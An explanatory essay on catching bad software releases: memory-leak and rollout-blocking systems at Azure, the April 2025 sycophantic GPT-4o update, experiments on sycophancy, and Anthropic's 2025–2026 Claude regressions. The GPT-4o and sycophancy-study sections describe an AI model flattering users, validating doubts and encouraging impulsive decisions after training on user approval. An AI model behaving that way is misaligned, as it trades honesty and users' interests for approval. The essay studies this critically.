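RESIN, the leak detector described earlier, can find such leaks because it tracks the number of machines in each range of memory use over a long period. It uses 20 ranges, from 50 megabytes to 50 gigabytes, and compares the latest five days with the ten days before. The count for each range also includes machines in all the higher ranges, because otherwise a general fall in memory use would push machines into a lower range and look like a leak there.

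When a count rises abnormally, RESIN examines individual machines to find the ones that are leaking memory. On a few of these machines, it then records which parts of the program are holding memory, which helps developers find the bug. Until they fix it, RESIN can restart the program or, as a last resort, the whole machine.

RESIN reported 564 suspected leaks in 14 months. Developers resolved 291 of the reports and judged seven of those to be false alarms, mostly caused by new features that needed more memory. The other 273 were unresolved, so the number of false alarms may be higher. Lou and colleagues found four leaks that RESIN had missed or that developers had noticed first. Virtual machine startup failures due to low memory fell to a tenth of their earlier level.

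RESIN usually raises an alert within two hours of a leak becoming clear, but a slow leak may take weeks to become clear, and the rollout may have finished by then. Restarting programs limits the damage in the meantime and is more practical than holding every release for a month to check for leaks.

### How Gandalf decides which rollout to stop

A large company has many rollouts in progress at once, so engineers can detect a fault without knowing which release to stop. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day in 2018, and about 45% of clusters (groups of machines) received more than one a day. The talk *Gray failure* explains that Azure's older monitoring software checked each cluster separately and, when rollouts overlapped, attributed a fault to one of them at random.

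*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that Azure built to solve this problem. The system collects data on failures and performance, along with a record of which machine received which update and when.

Gandalf first detects anomalies. A general error code can cover several faults, so Gandalf removes details such as customer numbers from the error messages and groups similar messages. For each group, it uses the past 30 days to forecast the number of errors each hour, and it flags a count that differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations.

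Next, Gandalf looks for a rollout to blame. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component that Azure updated there beforehand, and as a veto in favor of every component updated there afterward, since a later update can't have caused it. Gandalf combines the votes and vetoes from all machines into a score for each component:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ log((*P*ᵢ − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

*P*ᵢ is the number of votes within a given period after the update, and *B* is the number of vetoes in the 72 hours before it. The periods are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since the update. Their weights *w*ᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, with shorter periods weighted more because a fault that appears soon after an update is more likely to come from it. With 40 votes, 4 vetoes give a fraction of 37/5, which raises the score, while 30 vetoes give 11/31, which lowers it because the machines were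 already failing before the update.

Gandalf also calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received the update, and rules out the update if the share is below a limit. Li and colleagues used 80%. Gandalf then blames the remaining component with the highest score. It gradually reduces the blame on older updates, so that it doesn't blame them for a familiar fault caused by a new update.

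Finally, Gandalf decides whether the fault is serious enough to stop the rollout. It uses a statistical classifier, trained on past rollouts that engineers have labeled, and bases the decision on the number of machines, clusters and customers affected. If the decision is "no-go", the deployment software halts the rollout, and the responsible team receives the evidence.

Gandalf runs two versions of this analysis in parallel. The fast one uses faults that occur within an hour of each update and takes about five minutes to reach a decision. The slower one uses 30 days of data and takes about three hours. In one rollout, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their network software, because the update had skipped one type of network card. Gandalf identified the right update even though many others were in progress.

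### How well Gandalf worked

Li and colleagues evaluated Gandalf over eight months, during which it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. They report a recall of 100%, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so missing a smaller regression would not lower this figure.

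For updates to the services that manage those machines, the Gandalf paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall across more than 1,200 regional rollouts. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Recall normally means the share of real faults caught, which would be 37 of 39, or 94.9%. The published 99.8% seems to be the share of all rollouts in which Gandalf didn't miss a fault. Either result is good, but the usual definition better shows how Gandalf performs when a release is bad.

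Azure's rollouts pass through test, canary and pilot stages before they reach production. Of the rollouts Gandalf blocked, it stopped 99.2% in those early stages and 0.8% early in production. These percentages exclude bad rollouts that Gandalf missed. Most of its false alarms came in the test and canary stages, where errors are more common and a delay does less harm.

Gandalf also cut the time to update the whole fleet by more than half. Before, managers had to check several sources of data and email other teams for approval.

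Engineers did not always trust Gandalf's decisions. In one case, Gandalf stopped an update to the service that allocates computing power because another service had begun to fail. The team was sure the failures were unrelated and overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the pilot stage, and the team then found that the update had caused the failures. A fix was already in place by the time pilot customers complained.

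The system still depends on developers' knowledge. They can give more weight to errors that usually indicate a bug and less to ones that are often harmless. When Li and colleagues removed these adjustments for newly appearing errors, recall fell by 73.2%.

### Newer work on automated decisions

Meta's system, which KL and colleagues describe, avoids some statistical errors by letting engineers skip a check on the smallest canaries, which provide too little data for a conclusion. Engineers can also test a new check on 30 days of past data to see which real faults it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. To catch damage outside the service being updated, the system automatically runs the checks of other services which that service depends on.

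Meta is also testing a machine-learning model that predicts whether a rollout will fail and recommends limits for the checks. On about 5% of services, it recommended limits that were 30% less strict without missing more faults. Engineers don't yet see these recommendations in their normal work, so the test can't show whether they would follow them.

For AI systems that change often, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the canary's size and duration based on the risk of the change, before anyone sees the results. A change in wording might need only a small canary, while new access to financial systems would need a larger one and stricter approval. The paper also warns against repeatedly checking a confidence interval designed to be checked once.

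*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers machine-learning models that engineers update because the incoming data have changed. The data may keep changing during the canary, and the changes may already have corrupted the new model's training. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin that triggers a rollback as settings to test instead of as fixed rules.

### Faults that produce no signal

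Of the two faults that Gandalf missed, one had incomplete logs and the other produced only general timeout messages, which hid the real cause. Microsoft Azure requires teams to register the signals for each new component so that Gandalf can analyze them.

Even complete logs won't help if a fault never produces an error. In the earlier example, the missing sales tax would give Gandalf no faults to count as votes. More traffic won't help either, because if the measured failure rate is the same for both versions, *p*₁ − *p*₂ is zero and the sample-size formula has no finite answer. Engineers have to measure something that the fault does change, such as the average tax per bill. They must also know which direction of change is bad, since a harmful release can improve a metric, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did with user ratings.

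## Why did good test results let the sycophantic GPT-4o update through?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the AI model most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. This is called sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The service kept running normally, so this was a behavioral regression, in which a system's behavior gets worse without any breakdown. The update had passed a small A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly assigned users, and users in the test had preferred it.

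### How approval entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

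The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. Engineers had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If a change moves 15% of the weight from the main signal to approval, the frank response still wins, by 0.685 to 0.645. If a second change moves another 15%, the flattering response wins by 0.69 to 0.67. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen no problem.

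OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and they also blame the weight the company gave to exchanges that users liked. All three accounts agree that user approval played a role, but none reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it's unclear how much the other changes contributed.

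### What each check found

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They tried these on some users, and a version known internally as HH did best.

| Check | Result for the update | What it could reveal about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed tasks before release | Generally good | Little, because none of those required for launch measured it |
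| Safety evaluations | Among the best candidates | Little, because they mostly looked for help given to malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off | A good deal, but only as a matter of judgment |
| Small A/B test | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | Nothing directly, and flattery could improve the result |

The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees they interviewed are right, OpenAI had already found the fault and decided that the other results mattered more.

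OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made them part of its launch process. This gap was surprising because OpenAI's own model guidelines discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI then chose to trust the favorable numbers over the unease of some experts. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that takes its title from OpenAI's account, considers this the biggest mistake. It was an understandable mistake, because blocking releases over a vague feeling will sometimes block good ones, and testers often dislike a change of tone simply because it's new.

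The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's first statement to late on April 29.

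### Why a larger A/B test would have made the same mistake

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses side by side, and patterns of use. The new reward signal also came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had therefore pushed the model toward responses that get a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-ups. Users give them to both useful answers and flattery, so the total doesn't distinguish between the two.

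Let *q* be the change in how useful the responses are and *s* the change in how much they flatter. If each unit of flattery raises approval by *a* and harms users by *b*, then

change in approval = *q* + *as*

change in benefit to users = *q* − *bs*.

If *q* = 1, *s* = 2 and *a* = *b* = 1, approval rises by 3 while users end up worse off by 1. Adding users to the test makes the estimate of the change in approval more precise but gives no information about whether users end up better or worse off.

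More data can make the wrong decision more likely. Suppose 70% of ratings for the old version are thumbs-ups and flattery raises this to 72%. With 2,000 independent ratings for each version, the test has about a 29% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement. With 8,100 ratings for each, the chance is 80%, and with 32,000 it is above 99.9%. A larger sample eventually reveals a fault that a test had too little statistical power to detect, but here it would make engineers more confident that the worse version was better.

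Choosing among several candidates probably made the problem worse. The candidates had all scored well on intelligence and safety, so they may have differed little in those qualities by the time users compared them. If so, tone could have decided which version users preferred, and the most popular version would tend to be the most flattering.

The control may also have been a poor standard. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, called GG internally. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. If GG was the control, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than a version that already flattered people.

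Sample size does matter for rare and severe harm. After OpenAI released GPT-5, a later model, its safety team examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. By the formula used earlier for failure rates, a test would need about 34,000 users per group to detect a doubling of that share. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could easily have run a test of that size. But the test would also have had to check for those signs, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

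### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

This explanation depends on people giving higher ratings to responses that are bad for them. Later experiments mostly support it.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Half talked to a sycophantic model, which endorsed their actions about as often as ordinary commercial models do, and half talked to a model that did not endorse their actions. Participants who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

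Across the three experiments, people also rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher. In two of the experiments, including the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again. A company that ran this as an A/B test and looked only at ratings and willingness to use the model again would have released the sycophantic model.

One weakness is that the other model disapproved of what participants had done, so some of the gap could reflect a dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic model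 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in three of the four groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of the models, and the fourth group had none. People who used the sycophantic model ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their mood was no worse. The effect was small, the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory, and they had steered the conversations toward questionable decisions, so this isn't strong evidence of widespread harm.

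The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, which takes about 400 people per group to detect with 80% power. OpenAI would have needed only a test of that size that ran for three weeks and asked users about their relationships. Asking the usual questions for longer would not have been enough, because participants rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful throughout the three weeks.

Another long experiment found that some of the appeal wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that differed in how much they encouraged a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion or claiming personal experiences. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. They rated the relationship-seeking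 versions as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points out of 100 in the first session, but by only 4 points in the twentieth.

People's attachment, however, grew over the weeks. They became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, yet four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. A month-long test that asked people how engaging the model was would have corrected much of the first impression, but one that tracked how strongly they wanted to come back might have made the model look better over time. Relationship-seeking is different from flattery, though, and the most intense versions were less popular than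 moderate ones.

People can recognize sycophancy if someone asks them about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than chatbots designed not to be. In most studies of people, 0.8 counts as a large difference. A short questionnaire in OpenAI's A/B test might therefore have exposed the problem. But Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described a sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", so the wording of the questions would matter a lot. The chatbots in the scale experiment were also designed to be extreme, and users may not notice a smaller change.

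Some users knowingly welcome this behavior. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings about it or related behavior in about 10%. Some people valued the chatbot as accessible emotional support. Their approval is a real preference, and a company shouldn't dismiss it as an error in the data. But a thumbs-up is hard to use in a release decision because it doesn't show whether it came from someone who needed comfort or someone who had just received bad advice.

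### Older lessons from search and advertising

Companies that run many A/B tests encountered this problem long before chatbots. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the poor results led people to click on more advertisements. Both figures were among the measures Bing's managers used to judge its progress.

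The researchers looked for a better measure by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The test's design fixes the number of users in each group, so the test can't show whether a change attracts more people. More queries per session may mean people are struggling. Sessions per user is the most informative part, because satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key component of its criterion for judging tests.

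That remedy would have failed with GPT-4o. The people who tried HH came back more often, and in the conflict experiments sycophancy increased the intention to return. A return visit to a search engine is decent evidence that the last visit was useful, whereas people may return to a chatbot because it was useful or because it made them feel good.

Advertising experiments show how long delayed effects can take to appear. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) distinguishes the effect during an experiment from the effect after launch, once users have changed their habits. Google's example was ads blindness, where showing more ads brings in more money at first, but people learn to ignore ads if many of them are poor.

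Measuring this is hard because revenue also changes with the season and with other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. In the simpler one, one group of users sees the normal ads and another sees the new arrangement, usually for about three months. Then both groups see identical ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what the second group learned during the experiment.

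This gives no result until the three months are over, so Google added another group that also gets the new arrangement. Its members change at random every day, so they nearly always see the normal advertisements and have normal habits. On any given day, engineers can compare them with users who have had the same new arrangement for weeks, and the two groups differ only in their past experience. These studies led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers report was good for both users and the business.

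The music service Pandora found a similarly important delayed effect. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the amount of advertising as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

An AI company could borrow Google's design by giving two groups different models for a month, then giving both the same model and seeing whether one group had become more dependent on it or less willing to check its answers. The main obstacle is time. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, or about one every ten weeks, so a three-month study would often end after OpenAI had replaced the version being studied. The company would also need to decide what counts as harm, because usage logs record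 the clicks Google could count but not effects on a user's judgment or friendships.

### The fault was caught within days

A defender of OpenAI's process could say it limited the damage. The company recognized the fault two days after the rollout finished and had removed the update by about April 29, whereas PagerDuty's engineers spent five months on their frozen ZooKeeper leader.

User complaints, rather than the A/B metrics, exposed the problem quickly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's most vocal users began complaining right away. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Such an example is easy to understand and share, and anyone can try the same prompt. In a small A/B test, a person who receives too much praise may dismiss it as one odd response, or believe it. When everybody has the new version, people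 can compare their conversations and see that it praises nearly everything.

Detecting the problem also depended on the flattery being absurd. GG had been in use for about a month when Altman acknowledged that it had the same fault to some degree. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. The default model did not become clearly less validating until GPT-5 in August.

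Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show what HH did, because it was available to everyone for only a few days and there is no comparison group for estimating how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But they suggest that public complaints are a poor way to detect the most serious harm, because someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret about the universe is unlikely to report a fault. Some delighted users with such beliefs had written to Altman in March.

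A slower rollout would probably have helped, though a larger A/B test of the same kind would not have. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in about a day. If it had stopped at 10% over the weekend, roughly 50 million weekly users would have had the update instead of 500 million, and some of them would very likely have posted the same complaints. That bake time would have let people read what users wrote, which an average rating doesn't show.

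### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or experts' impressions would be enough to block it, even if A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some models early, publish fuller release notes, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of personalities.

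The sycophancy tests appeared with the next major model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on conversations resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users with GPT-5.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If similar scoring produced the published results, training and testing both relied on one measure, which partly repeats the setup that failed in April. A sycophancy score measures the fault much more directly than a thumbs-up does, but a model could still learn to avoid the kinds of flattery the scoring detects and keep the kinds it misses. Ratings by people who had no part in the training would be a useful check.

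OpenAI has also published test results for smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* covers a change to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and introduces new tests, including one for emotional reliance.

Commercial pressure continued, however. That same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI began letting customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". This gives people more control but may do little to reduce sycophancy, because most participants in the choice experiment picked the sycophantic model after trying the alternatives.

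A decision in August 2026 raised some doubt about the promise to block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for new default models in ChatGPT, has no separate section on sycophancy, although it reports tests of emotional reliance. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of responses from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy, about three times the 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

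This decision was more defensible than the one in April 2025. In the online experiments, OpenAI looked for harmful responses instead of users' approval, and it had deliberately made the simulated conversations unusually difficult. The new model also did better on those conversations than the version from May 2026, which scored 85.2%. But OpenAI didn't report in the card how many conversations about self-harm the online experiments included. Such conversations are probably a small share of the total, so a modest test could easily have missed a real increase in harmful responses.

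## Why did Claude's quality regressions take weeks to find?

In January 2026, a configuration mismatch at Anthropic made its software send too many requests to some of the servers that run its Claude models. The servers returned errors for about two hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic's software had also sent requests to the wrong servers, but those servers returned worse answers instead of errors, and the fault lasted a month.

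That routing error was one of six changes that made Claude worse in August and September 2025 and in March and April 2026. Three were in the software that runs the models, and three were in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude reads, edits and runs a programmer's code. None of the six was in a model's weights, unlike the GPT-4o update, which changed the model itself.

| Change | In service | Likely effect for users |
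|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong configuration on some servers | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Faulty selection of words | Late August to September 4 or 12, 2025, depending on the model | Occasional badly chosen words |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
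| Earlier reasoning discarded | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices |
| Limit on the length of replies | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Slightly worse code |

### A routing error that fell on a few users

In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing servers that would give Sonnet 4 a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens. From August 5, a bug sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave worse answers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic doesn't explain why the answers were worse. It may be because some techniques for extending a context window reduce quality on short texts.

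On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the service spreads requests among its servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the bug was active had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

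The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's later messages would probably go to the same kind of server as the first. AI services often do this because a server that has just processed a conversation can continue it with less work. Here, it concentrated the bad answers among fewer users. Suppose that 1,000 people send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong server and get bad answers. If the software routes each message independently, about 330 people get a bad answer, and most of them get only one. If the routing is completely sticky, eight people get 50 bad answers each.

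The eight people would be sure that Claude had become worse, and nearly everyone they asked would disagree. Sticky routing also makes the fault harder to detect statistically, because one user's messages are not independent evidence. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes. The company hasn't published how many bad answers the affected 30% received, so the figure could mean a mild annoyance for many people or a month of serious problems for some.

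Customers who reached Claude through other companies saw much less of the problem. The error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and fewer than one in 250,000 on Google's Vertex AI. A Vertex customer who reported that Claude was working perfectly and a Claude Code user who complained were both almost certainly right. This is another case of differential observability, but here the users disagreed with one another as well as with the monitors.

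Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but it did not reach all of Anthropic's own servers until September 16 or Bedrock until September 18.

### How the most likely word could disappear

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token in its vocabulary, it calculates a score, which the software converts into a probability. As Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, the software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

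exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Lower temperatures favor the most likely token, and at zero the software always picks it.

With many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, even a tiny chance of picking an absurd one would occasionally produce nonsense. Anthropic therefore uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%.

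Ranking the tokens takes time because each model runs across dozens of chips, which have to exchange data. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, Anthropic saved time with an approximate top-k operation, which finds roughly the *k* most likely tokens. A common method is to divide the tokens into groups and keep only the most likely token in each. If the second and third most likely tokens are in the same group, the third is lost, which rarely matters. The most likely token overall should always survive, because it ranks first in whichever group it is in.

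In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, because it mixed number formats. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven bits for the fraction (Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* describes its layout). The TPU compiler, which translates programs into the chip's instructions, converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format and left others in 16 bits.

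For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010. Near that value, bfloat16 can represent only numbers about 0.002 apart, so it rounds the probability to 0.4004. One operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4010. A second operation keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the 16-bit value of 0.4004. Since 0.4004 is less than 0.4010, the second operation discards the most likely token.

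The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a latent bug in the approximate top-k operation. With certain model configurations and batch sizes, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token at any temperature.

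Losing that token can change an answer a lot. If the most likely token has a probability of 95% and the next has 3%, removing the first leaves the rest with a combined 5%. The second token's chance then rises from 3% to 0.03/0.05, or 60%.

The bug was very hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran just before and after, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Similarly, the faults in two of ByteDance's GPUs did not appear during detailed checks. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary CPU. A prompt could work perfectly once and fail on the next attempt, which was hard to recognize as a fault because Claude words its answers differently each time.

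Anthropic restored the old code for its Haiku 3.5 model on September 4. On September 9, its status page, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), listed the problem as resolved. Three days later, prompted by user reports, engineers found it in Opus 3 as well. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but restored the old code there too, as a precaution. They then switched to an exact top-k operation, which is slightly less efficient, and used 32-bit numbers in more of the calculation.

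The remaining fault of August 2025 also affected token choice. A misconfiguration on some TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting. This was the easiest of the three faults to recognize, and Anthropic removed it after eight days. Anthropic now tests new versions for unexpected characters before release, which would catch this symptom but not a badly chosen English word.

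### Why the checks of 2025 passed

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and measures of speed. Engineers also try it themselves and deploy it to small canary groups first. None of these checks stopped the three faults. The servers answered promptly and without errors, so the usual health signals looked normal.

The offline evaluations measured the quality of answers but were not sensitive enough to catch the regressions. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, Claude may write a wrong word in a program and correct it after the program fails. An evaluation that grades only the finished program records a success, even though a user would have watched Claude make a strange mistake and spend time fixing it.

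Averages would have hidden the routing error even if the misrouted answers were much worse. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server was 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. Average accuracy would have dropped by 0.08 points at first, when 0.8% of requests were affected, and by 1.6 points in the worst hour, when 16% were. A model that gets about 70% of 1,000 test questions right can score almost three points higher or lower by chance, so the test could miss either drop. An evaluation that doesn't pass through the same routing as customers' requests can't detect a routing error, so Anthropic decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

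The remaining evidence was users' complaints, which began in early August. At first they looked like the usual variation in feedback, so Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month, when they became more frequent and persistent. By then two more faults had started or were about to start. Each fault produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports contradicted one another and didn't suggest a single cause.

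Anthropic also had no good way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. The link was hard to see because load balancing normally affects speed, not answer quality, and the bug that made the change harmful was already more than three weeks old.

Finally, engineers could not freely read the bad conversations, a difficulty that Willison (2025) highlights. Anthropic limits when its staff can see what users write, especially if the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. These limits protect people who discuss private matters or confidential code with Claude, and faster diagnosis is a weak reason to remove them. But when a user stops using Claude without complaining, engineers have almost no evidence of what went wrong.

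### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the service other companies' programs use to access Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the faults to three changes.

The first was a deliberate decision. Claude can write out its reasoning before answering, and more reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the reasoning effort in Claude Code to "high". Some users then waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was only slightly less intelligent at "medium" effort and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made that the default on March 4.

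Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company changed the default back to high. Anthropic had announced the original change in the product itself, so the 34-day delay did not come from trouble finding the cause. The company had evidence of a small loss in quality and a large gain in speed, and it needed a month of complaints to conclude that users valued the two differently than it had. A canary that measured latency would have shown a clear improvement. Many people never change a default, so the number who kept the new setting was weak evidence that they liked it.

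The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Each time a user sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed text so that they don't have to process it again, but that text is normally gone after an hour without activity. The change was supposed to remove old reasoning from a conversation once, when a user returned after an hour, so that the servers would have less to reprocess.

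Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, the program removed old reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current work. It still had access to its code changes but, increasingly, not to its reasons for making them. The removals also prevented the servers from reusing cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than they expected.

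The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that finished in a few minutes could not trigger it. Staff do leave sessions idle that long, but two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for them to find. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

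Many Anthropic employees were also using a different version of Claude Code for testing new features. Using your own product is a good way to find faults only if you use the same version as your customers. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

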